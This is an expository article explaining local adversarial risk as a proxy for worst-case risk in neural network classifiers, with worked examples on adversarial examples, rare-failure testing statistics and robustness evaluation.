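# Local adversarial risk as a proxy for worst-case risk in neural network classifiers

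## Classifiers, losses and small changes to an input

Local adversarial risk measures how badly a machine learning model can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. Researchers use it mostly for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes, and especially for neural network classifiers. A neural network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel one of them after a change that no person would notice. Local adversarial risk is computed by taking the worst result in a small region around each input and averaging over the inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) treats this average as a proxy for the worst failure on any input, which nobody can compute directly.

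### From an image to a label

A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An image with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and each number is one coordinate.

A neural network classifier is a function f that takes such a point x and returns one score, often called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual construction as a chain of layers, each of which combines a matrix of weights, a vector of constants called biases and a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, after which f stays fixed.

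The simplest classifier of this kind has one layer and no nonlinear function. Lecture slides by Dhruv Batra work through a toy case with an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a bias of 1.1, so the cat score is

$$0.2\cdot 56-0.5\cdot 231+0.1\cdot 24+2.0\cdot 2+1.1=-96.8.$$

The same sum with the other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide has 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the bias.) The prediction is "dog". Real images need longer sums. In the example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, a linear classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten class scores, using 30,720 weights and ten biases.

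Later arguments depend less on the scores themselves than on the gap between them. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M(x,y)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x).$$

A prediction is correct when its margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. If the four-pixel image shows a dog, the margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15. If it shows a cat, the margin is −96.8 − 437.9 = −534.7. To turn a correct prediction into an error, someone has to push the margin below zero by making any wrong class score higher than the right one.

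### Two ways to count a mistake

A loss measures how bad a prediction is, given the correct label. The 0–1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Its average over a set of labelled images is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The 0–1 loss is easy to interpret but of little use for training, because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes the loss, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust them.

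Training therefore relies on a smoother loss, most often the cross-entropy. It starts from the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Papers often report the probability of the predicted class as the network's "confidence". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. The study notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) write it in two equivalent forms:

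$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}=-f_y+\log\sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is near zero when the correct class has almost all the probability, and it has no upper limit. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin. With more classes that expression is a lower bound, so every error has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, and a confident error can have a much larger one. In the four-pixel example with "cat" as the correct label, the cross-entropy is 534.7 and the 0–1 loss is 1. A correct prediction can also have a cross-entropy above 0.69 if the network spreads its probability over many classes, so no single threshold on the cross-entropy separates correct predictions from errors.

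### Where the inputs come from

A classifier's loss on one image is little evidence of how well it performs in general. Assessing general performance requires a description of the images the classifier will be given. In the theory, this description is the data distribution D, a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label. The support of D is the set of all labelled inputs that D can produce, however rarely.

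The support is much smaller than the set of inputs for which f returns scores. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Automobiles and trucks are separate classes, and neither includes pickup trucks. A photograph of a pickup truck therefore has no correct label and lies outside the support of the distribution that the collection represents, but a network trained on the collection will still return ten scores for it.

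Nobody knows D for photographs, so researchers work with samples from it, which they split into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the weights and biases on the training set until the average loss is low. Researchers use the test set only to measure the finished classifier. The average loss on the test set estimates the expected risk, which is the average loss over D. This estimate relies on the assumption that the test images are independent draws from the same distribution that the classifier will face in use, which fails when someone deliberately picks inputs to cause errors.

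Three image datasets recur in the research:

- MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 784 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, frog and ship, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet consists of larger photographs, and the usual task has 1,000 classes.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 coordinates.

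### How far apart two images are

"A small change" needs a definition, and most of the literature takes one of two distances. Let x and x′ be two images with the same number of coordinates. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate:

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-x'_i|.$$

The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates:

$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

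A limit on the ℓ∞ distance caps the change to each coordinate separately, so all coordinates can change by the full limit at once. A limit on the ℓ2 distance caps the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few coordinates or a very slight change to all of them.

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031. Computers store each colour value in one byte, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit therefore lets each red, green and blue value in an image change independently by up to eight steps, so a red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this limit for its public ranking of classifiers, along with 4/255 for ImageNet and an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

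An image can satisfy either limit while violating the other. If every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by exactly 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, the ℓ2 distance is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A change spread evenly over the image can move each colour value by only about 2.3 steps of 1/255 before it reaches the ℓ2 limit. If only one colour value changes, the ℓ2 limit allows a jump of 127 steps, far more than the 8 allowed under the ℓ∞ limit.

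### The discovery of adversarial examples

People attacked classifiers before neural networks became good at recognising images. Goodfellow's (2016) lecture timeline of the subject goes back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and others studied how spammers could get past the linear classifiers in spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages. Those edits are easy to see, though, and few researchers expected a network that recognises photographs well to fail on a photograph that looks unchanged.

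Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that such networks do fail in this way. They took correctly classified images and used an optimisation algorithm to look for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with changes that were hard or impossible to see. On MNIST, they compared their altered digits with digits under much heavier random noise. The network classified 51% of the noisy digits correctly but none of the altered ones, a gap that general sensitivity to noise could not explain. The altered images also often fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training images, so the effect was unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

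The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for these inputs. Goodfellow (2018), the co-author who coined it, later wrote that the field has no standard definition. He prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err. Research on local adversarial risk uses the term more narrowly, for an input that is within a stated distance of an ordinary input, has the same correct label and is misclassified.

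A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that most introductions to the subject repeat. They altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google. For each coordinate of the input, they worked out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, and moved the coordinate by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the new image, which looks the same to a person, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures. The cross-entropy loss for the correct label rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since the probability of "panda" was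 at most 0.7% for the new image.

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation for why such tiny changes matter, and it needs only a linear score. Let the score be the sum of the coordinates times their weights, and let each coordinate move by at most ε. The largest possible rise comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, the score then rises by

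$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

The ℓ∞ distance stays at ε regardless of the number of coordinates n, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, one coordinate contributes only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together contribute 0.96. If the direction were instead chosen at random for each coordinate, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. This cancellation fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with random noise on MNIST. The same argument applies to margins, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear.

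For linear classifiers this calculation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images. When they altered the images with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

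For deep networks, this explanation is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose components such as ReLU because their nearly linear behavior makes networks easier to train, and that this behavior also leaves the networks open to the same accumulation of small changes. Their evidence was that their one-step method, which treats the loss as linear, works on deep networks too. One such network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Later attacks needed even smaller changes on large images. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3, another ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step out of 255.

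Test error does not reveal any of this. The classifier for 3s and 7s had a low test error, and that figure was accurate for the images it covered. Worst-case risk is the highest loss on any labelled input in the support, but no one can search the support exhaustively. The CIFAR-10 format alone allows 256 to the power of 3,072 different images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nobody has a list of the ones that belong to the support. Researchers therefore need another measure when the average is not enough.

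## Why a low average error can hide severe failures

For a classifier f, a loss ℓ and a data distribution D, the expected risk is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

which is the loss on every labelled input, weighted by how often D produces that input. With a test set of n independent draws, its estimate is the plain average

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

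This estimate is unbiased. It may be too high or too low on any one test set, but over many test sets of the same size it averages out to R(f).

Uesato and colleagues raised two concerns about relying on expected risk when a single failure could be catastrophic. A classifier with low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input, and if the loss has no upper limit, the estimated risk can vary enormously between test sets. The worst inputs may also be so rare that the test set contains none of them. More test data eventually finds these failures and makes the estimate more stable, but the average still doesn't show how badly the classifier does on its worst inputs.

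### Averaging dilutes a rare failure

Suppose that classifier A loses 1 on one input in 100 and nothing on the rest, while classifier B loses 1,000 on one input in 100,000 and nothing on the rest. Then

$$R(A)=\frac{1}{100}\cdot 1=0.01,\qquad R(B)=\frac{1}{100{,}000}\cdot 1{,}000=0.01.$$

The worst-case risk is 1 for A and 1,000 for B. Someone who knew both expected risks exactly, with no sampling error, could not tell the two classifiers apart. A failure with probability p and loss L adds pL to the average, so a failure of any severity can vanish from the average if it is rare enough. (The average also hides whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one group of inputs.)

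Cross-entropy loss can reach 1,000, and it reached 534.7 in the four-pixel example. The 0–1 loss also hides the difference between A and B, because it counts each of B's failures as 1. B then has an error rate of 0.001% against A's 1%, so a ranking by accuracy puts B far ahead. Whether B should rank higher depends on how much harm its failures do, which the 0–1 loss doesn't measure.

### Sampling misses a rare failure

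In practice nobody knows R(B), and a tester has to estimate it. Take a test set of 10,000 inputs, the size of the one in CIFAR-10. Each draw avoids B's failures with probability 0.99999, so the whole test set avoids them with probability

$$0.99999^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.905.$$

About nine test sets in ten therefore give B an estimated risk of exactly 0. A test set with one failure gives 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, which is ten times too high, and no test set of this size can give the correct value of 0.01. Classifier A fails more often, so the same test set will contain about 100 of its failures, and its estimated risk will usually fall between 0.008 and 0.012. A tester who compares the two classifiers will most likely find A near 0.01 and B at 0, and will choose B.

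A clean test record does still support a weaker conclusion. Let p be the unknown probability that a random input causes a failure. All n independent tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

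$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact form for small trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation, for n above 30, to surgeons who report complication rates of zero.

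For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.0003, or one input in 3,333. The bound is correct, since B's true failure rate is thirty times lower, but it offers little reassurance. If each failure has a loss of 1,000, a rate of 0.0003 would mean an expected risk of 0.3. Very low failure rates are impractical to verify by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁸, a tester needs about 300 million tests without a failure, or 30,000 test sets the size of CIFAR-10's.

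The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using a 95% bound to be conservative may backfire when the bound is used in a further calculation. For example, a tester who mistook B's bound of 0.3 for its expected risk would reject B in favour of a classifier with a well-measured risk of 0.2, which is twenty times worse than B on average. Winkler and colleagues prefer that the analyst state what is already known about the failure rate and account for the full range of uncertainty in the decision.

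The rule of three assumes that tests are independent draws from the distribution in use and that the tester fixed their number beforehand. Developers often look at the results as they test and then decide whether to continue. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. Like the rule of three, it concerns how often new failures occur, not how severe they are.

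### Large losses make the estimate unstable

The variance of a test-set estimate is the variance of a single loss divided by n. For a classifier that loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{pL^2-(pL)^2}{n}.$$

A and B have the same pL, so the difference comes from the extra factor of L in the first term. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true expected risk.

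| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected risk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case risk | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no failure in 10,000 tests | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 0.905 |
| Standard error with 10,000 tests | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Tests needed for a standard error of 0.001 | about 10,000 | about 10 million |

For B, the standard error with 10,000 tests is three times the quantity the tester wants to measure. Raising L while keeping pL at 0.01 raises the variance in proportion, so the variance has no upper limit if the loss has none. Testers are unlikely to notice this problem, because they normally calculate the standard error from the spread of the losses they observed. In nine test sets out of ten, every observed loss for B is 0, so the calculated standard error is also 0.

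A known limit on the loss makes a guarantee possible. If every loss lies between 0 and a, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of tests that ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected risk exceeds its estimate by less than t:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

At t = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 15,000 tests for the 0–1 loss, where a = 1, and about 15 billion for a loss with a = 1,000. If the loss has no upper limit a, the inequality doesn't give a number of tests.

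Ordinary averages may be unreliable when very large losses are not rare enough, so Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015) study a more robust estimate in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*. Such an estimate can make better use of the losses in the sample, but it can't reveal a failure that the sample doesn't contain. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* about every method that relies on uninformed random sampling alone.

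### What random testing costs in practice

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* is about control agents, which are programs that choose actions step by step, for example to steer a car. The statistical problem is the same as for classifiers, because the tester draws a random starting condition, runs the agent for one episode and records whether it failed.

The paper's motivating example is a company that builds self-driving cars and decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that the car meets this standard. Even 100 million miles without a crash would be weak evidence, because a car that crashes at exactly the break-even rate would achieve this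 37% of the time. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require about 300 million miles without a crash.

Uesato and colleagues then compared random testing with a search they had designed, calculating the expected number of episodes before the first failure under each. They did this for five trained agents in each of two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of the race track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, a simulated body with 21 joint movements had to stay standing from a random pose, and a failure was a fall.

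| Task | Random testing, median (range) | Learned search, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The developers trained each humanoid agent for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need about 330,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the median agent fall even once. Most evaluations are much shorter than training, so most would have shown no falls.

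The learned search uses a second network to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. This network needs many examples of failure, and the finished agent hardly ever fails, so Uesato and colleagues took examples from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They left out the very beginning, when it failed almost constantly. For each episode, they also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To test the finished agent, the search draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and scores them all with the predictor, which takes little compute. It then runs the agent only from the start with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

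An early agent's failures can help find the final agent's failures if the same starts are difficult for both. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is a product g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the start x and h only on the agent θ. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, it yields 100 times as many examples for learning g in the same number of episodes. The factor h is hard to learn for the final agent, but it multiplies every start's score equally, so it doesn't affect which start scores highest. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the search would fail if the final agent failed in entirely new ways. The researchers saw this danger when they tried a simpler method, replaying the starts on which agents had failed during training. One humanoid agent failed on none of them but still fell from other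 poses.

The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate through importance sampling, which runs the agent more often from starts with a high predicted risk and gives each failure there a smaller weight to compensate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every start from which the agent can fail has some chance of being selected. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, random testing needed 11,000 episodes in driving and 510,000 in the humanoid task, while importance sampling with the predictor needed 750 and 15,000. But if the predictor badly underestimates the risk of some starts that can lead to failure, an estimate from a limited number of episodes will often be too low.

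Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. In much longer tests, only two of the 50 versions never failed, so at least 34 of the 36 had seemed free of failures only because they were tested too little.

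Later research extends these ideas to language models. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) mentions work that uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes another approach, in which the tester scores each input by how close it came to causing a failure, then extrapolates from the highest scores to forecast the worst failure in deployment. The forecast tends to be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that the system will meet there.

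### A more accurate classifier that fails under attack

Failures can be even better hidden in a classifier than they were in the control agents. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives an example on CIFAR-10. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher was trained on images altered to raise its loss, which makes a network harder to fool. One student learned to match the teacher on unaltered images only. Two others also learned to match it when their own inputs were altered. All the networks had the same seven-layer architecture.

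Melis and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on ordinary test images and again under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with each image changed by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Student, unaltered images only | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Student, altered images only | 77.08% | 41.64% |
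| Student, both kinds | 76.47% | 42.38% |

Of 10,000 test images, the student trained only on unaltered images classifies 237 more correctly than its teacher. Under attack, it classifies 52 correctly, compared with 4,248 for the teacher. Anyone who chose among these four networks by test accuracy would pick the one with almost no robustness. The architecture can't be the cause, since the other two students kept nearly all of the teacher's accuracy under attack. With a smaller limit of 2/255 and a different teacher, the pattern was weaker but still clear. The student trained on unaltered images had 89.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 30.72% under attack, while its teacher had 88.67% and 72.41%.

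The student's weakness is certain, because each successful attack produces an image that the student misclassifies. The teacher's 42.48% is less certain, since a stronger attack might lower it. Differences between training runs could shift these figures a little, but are unlikely to shift them by 42 percentage points.

The student's test accuracy of 81.32% is a sound estimate of its accuracy on ordinary photographs. A larger test set of such photographs would only have confirmed that estimate, because it would almost never include the patterns of small changes that an attack finds. By contrast, random testing would eventually have revealed the humanoid agents' falls, because the dangerous poses came from the same distribution as the safe ones.

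### When the average is the right target

Expected risk is still a suitable measure for some purposes. Suppose a program sorts holiday photographs and its owner has to correct each error. The loss from each error is bounded, the total loss depends only on the number of errors, and nobody is trying to fool the program. The owner should then prefer the student with 81.32% accuracy, which makes 237 fewer errors per 10,000 images than its teacher. Expected risk is also practical to estimate, since 15,000 tests are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, and Uesato and colleagues accept that random testing is fairly efficient for bounded losses.

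The same argument can apply to A and B. Over a billion inputs, each has a total loss of about 10 million, and B's total will typically be within about 1% of that figure. An operator who runs the classifier that often, can absorb a loss of 1,000 and has measured the losses correctly is right to treat A and B as equals. Even the car company in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* is trying to maximise an average, but a rare event dominates that average and random testing is slow to find it.

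The argument fails when a single loss is unacceptable or the operator would not survive it, because later successes can't make up for that loss. The argument also fails when someone else chooses the inputs. B's expected risk is 0.01 only because D produces a failing input once in 100,000 draws. An attacker who finds one such input can submit it every time, which makes B's average loss on the attacker's inputs 1,000.

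## Replacing the worst case with the worst nearby input

An attacker who can submit any input in the support, as often as they like, can push a classifier's average loss up to its worst-case risk:

$$R_{\max}(f)=\sup_{(x,y)\in\operatorname{supp}(D)}\ell(f(x),y).$$

"Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no loss on the support exceeds. For 8-bit images the support is finite, so the supremum is the highest loss. The formula contains no probabilities, so a failure counts fully no matter how rarely D produces it.

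Uesato and colleagues name two obstacles to computing this quantity. The first is that the number of inputs to search grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. There are about 4.3 billion four-pixel greyscale images. A computer checking a billion images per second would get through them in about four seconds, but would need 585 years to check every eight-pixel image.

The second obstacle is that the search requires knowing which images belong to the support and how each should be labeled, and nobody has this information. A rule that supplied the correct label for every image would already be a perfect classifier, so there would be no reason to train another.

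Even if the worst-case risk were known, it would be of limited use under the 0–1 loss, because a single error anywhere in the support makes it 1. The teacher network of Melis and colleagues is far harder to fool than the student trained only on unaltered images, but both mislabel some unaltered images, so both have a worst-case risk of 1. Worst-case risk can distinguish perfect classifiers from imperfect ones but can't rank the imperfect ones. Under the cross-entropy loss, their worst-case risks would differ, but each would depend on only one input.

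### A separate search around each input

Local adversarial risk replaces the single search over the whole support with a small search around each input, then averages the results:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The neighbourhood N_ε(x) is the set of inputs within distance ε of x. Uesato and colleagues include only inputs in the support. The formula describes a game with two moves. First, a labelled input (x, y) is drawn at random from D. Then an opponent who knows the classifier replaces x with the neighbour x′ that has the highest loss. The opponent does not control which x is drawn. Under the 0–1 loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified input in their neighbourhood, counting the input itself.

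Restricting the search to a neighbourhood of x still leaves too many inputs to try them all. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options, so a neighbourhood can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. But the search can start at x, which is close to every allowed input, and follow the slope of the loss, as the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues did. Uesato and colleagues point to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm that takes many small steps and moves back to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the neighbourhood. Such a search may miss the highest loss, so it gives only a lower estimate of adversarial risk, while a proof can give an upper one.

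The restriction also removes the need for new labels. The test set supplies the label y for x, and if ε is small enough, y is also the correct label for every x′ in the neighbourhood. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after each colour value has changed by at most 8/255. Someone still has to judge how small ε must be for labels to stay the same, but only once rather than for every image.

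Because the formula averages over D, a tester can estimate adversarial risk from a test set in the same way as expected risk. The highest loss in a neighbourhood has one value for each labelled input, so a tester who could compute it exactly would need no more test inputs under Hoeffding's inequality than for expected risk. The average also makes it possible to compare imperfect classifiers. On the test images of Melis and colleagues, the adversarial risk is at least 0.5752 for the teacher and at least 0.9948 for the student.

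Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues at DeepMind later used the same proxy for ImageNet classifiers in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. They mainly used attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, because an attack that accepts any wrong class may only make the classifier confuse two similar dog breeds. The 0–1 loss counts that confusion as an error, so their figures can understate the adversarial risk. Their claim that adversarial risk "enables us to approximate the worst-case risk in a tractable way" is too strong, because adversarial risk is only a lower bound on worst-case risk, and the gap can be almost as large as the loss allows.

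### Between the average and the worst case

The three risks have a fixed order,

$$R(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R_{\max}(f),$$

if every neighbourhood stays inside the support and the correct label doesn't change within it. The proof takes five steps:

1. Every input x is at distance zero from itself, so it belongs to its own neighbourhood. The highest loss in the neighbourhood is therefore at least the loss on x.
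2. This is true of every labelled input, so it remains true after averaging over D. Hence R(f) ≤ R_ε(f).
3. Now take any x′ in the neighbourhood of x. By the two conditions, x′ with the label y belongs to the support, so its loss is at most R_max(f).
4. Since no input in the neighbourhood has a loss above R_max(f), neither does the supremum over the neighbourhood.
5. An average of numbers that are all at most R_max(f) is also at most R_max(f). Hence R_ε(f) ≤ R_max(f).

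Only the second inequality needs these conditions. It can fail without them because the search might then find a loss that the worst-case risk doesn't cover.

A larger radius ε adds inputs to each neighbourhood and removes none, so adversarial risk never falls as ε grows. At ε = 0 it equals the expected risk. It reaches the worst-case risk only if the highest loss near almost every input is R_max(f).

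Adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk, so it can show that a classifier is unacceptable but not that it is safe to accept. Suppose a developer can tolerate a cross-entropy loss of at most 2 on any input. An adversarial risk of 3 rules the classifier out, because its worst-case risk must be at least 3. An adversarial risk of 0.1 doesn't establish that the classifier is acceptable, because its worst-case risk could still be 1,000. Under the 0–1 loss, the bound adds little, because one ordinary test error already proves that the worst-case risk is 1. Adversarial risk is more useful there as a measure of how many inputs have an error nearby.

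Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that low adversarial risk gives assurance about a model only at a fixed set of points, whereas low worst-case risk would give it for the model as a whole. They defend the proxy as a simpler setting in which to study worst-case guarantees and as a necessary step toward them. A classifier that fails badly near ordinary inputs can't have low worst-case risk, but removing those failures isn't sufficient to achieve it.

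An extreme case shows how far apart the two risks can be. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on one isolated cluster of inputs, which D produces once in a million draws, and every other input in the support is more than ε away from the cluster. An input outside the cluster then has no errors in its neighbourhood and contributes 0, while an input inside it contributes 1. Under the 0–1 loss,

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=10^{-6}\cdot 1+(1-10^{-6})\cdot 0=10^{-6},\qquad R_{\max}(f)=1.$$

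The expected risk is also 10⁻⁶, so the local search adds nothing. About 99% of test sets with 10,000 inputs contain no input from the cluster. For those sets, even a perfect search of every neighbourhood finds no errors, because no search starts close enough to the cluster.

If the same cluster is moved to lie within ε of 3% of all inputs, which have the same correct label, the expected risk is still 10⁻⁶, but the adversarial risk rises to 0.03. A tester who draws inputs at random needs a million draws on average to see a failure, while one who also searches each neighbourhood perfectly needs about 33. Measuring adversarial risk is therefore a good way to find rare errors close to common inputs. The altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues exposed errors of this kind.

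### A network small enough to solve by hand

For a very small network, the search can be exact. Take a network with two input coordinates, two ReLU units and two classes, positive and negative. The score for the positive class is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the score for the negative class is always 1. For an input whose correct class is the positive one, the margin is

$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1.$$

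The input x = (1, 0) belongs to the positive class. Its margin is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network classifies it correctly.

Under the ℓ∞ distance, the neighbourhood of (1, 0) is a square. The first coordinate can take any value from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the second any value from −ε to ε. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, every point x′ in the square satisfies

$$m(x')\ \ge\ (x'_1+x'_2)+(x'_1-x'_2)-1\ =\ 2x'_1-1\ \ge\ 2(1-\varepsilon)-1\ =\ 1-2\varepsilon.$$

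For ε up to 1, the lowest margin in the square is 1 − 2ε, at the point (1 − ε, 0). The two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−m)), is highest where the margin m is lowest.

| Radius ε | Lowest margin | A point where it occurs | Highest cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.31 | correct |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | correct throughout |
| 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.69 | tie along the left side |
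| 0.6 | −0.2 | (0.4, 0) | 0.80 | contains errors |

The exact safe radius of this input is 0.5, because every smaller square is free of errors and every larger one contains some. At a radius of 0.5, the two scores are equal along the left side of the square, where x₁ = 0.5.

Adversarial risk averages such results over many inputs. Suppose a test set has three inputs, (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0), all from the positive class, and that every point in the squares around them is also positive. For an input (a, 0) with a above 0.5, the same calculation gives a safe radius of a − 0.5, so the three safe radii are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The network classifies all three inputs correctly, so its test error is 0. Its estimated adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss is 0 for radii below 0.1, then 1/3 up to 0.5, 2/3 up to 1.5 and 1 beyond that, so the risk can't be interpreted without the radius.

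### The same risk as a worst case over shifted distributions

So far the opponent has altered one input at a time. Equivalently, the opponent can alter the whole data distribution D, and the classifier's expected risk is measured on the new distribution D′. This requires a distance between distributions. Any way of turning D into D′ by moving probability has a longest move, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞(D, D′) is the smallest possible length of that longest move.

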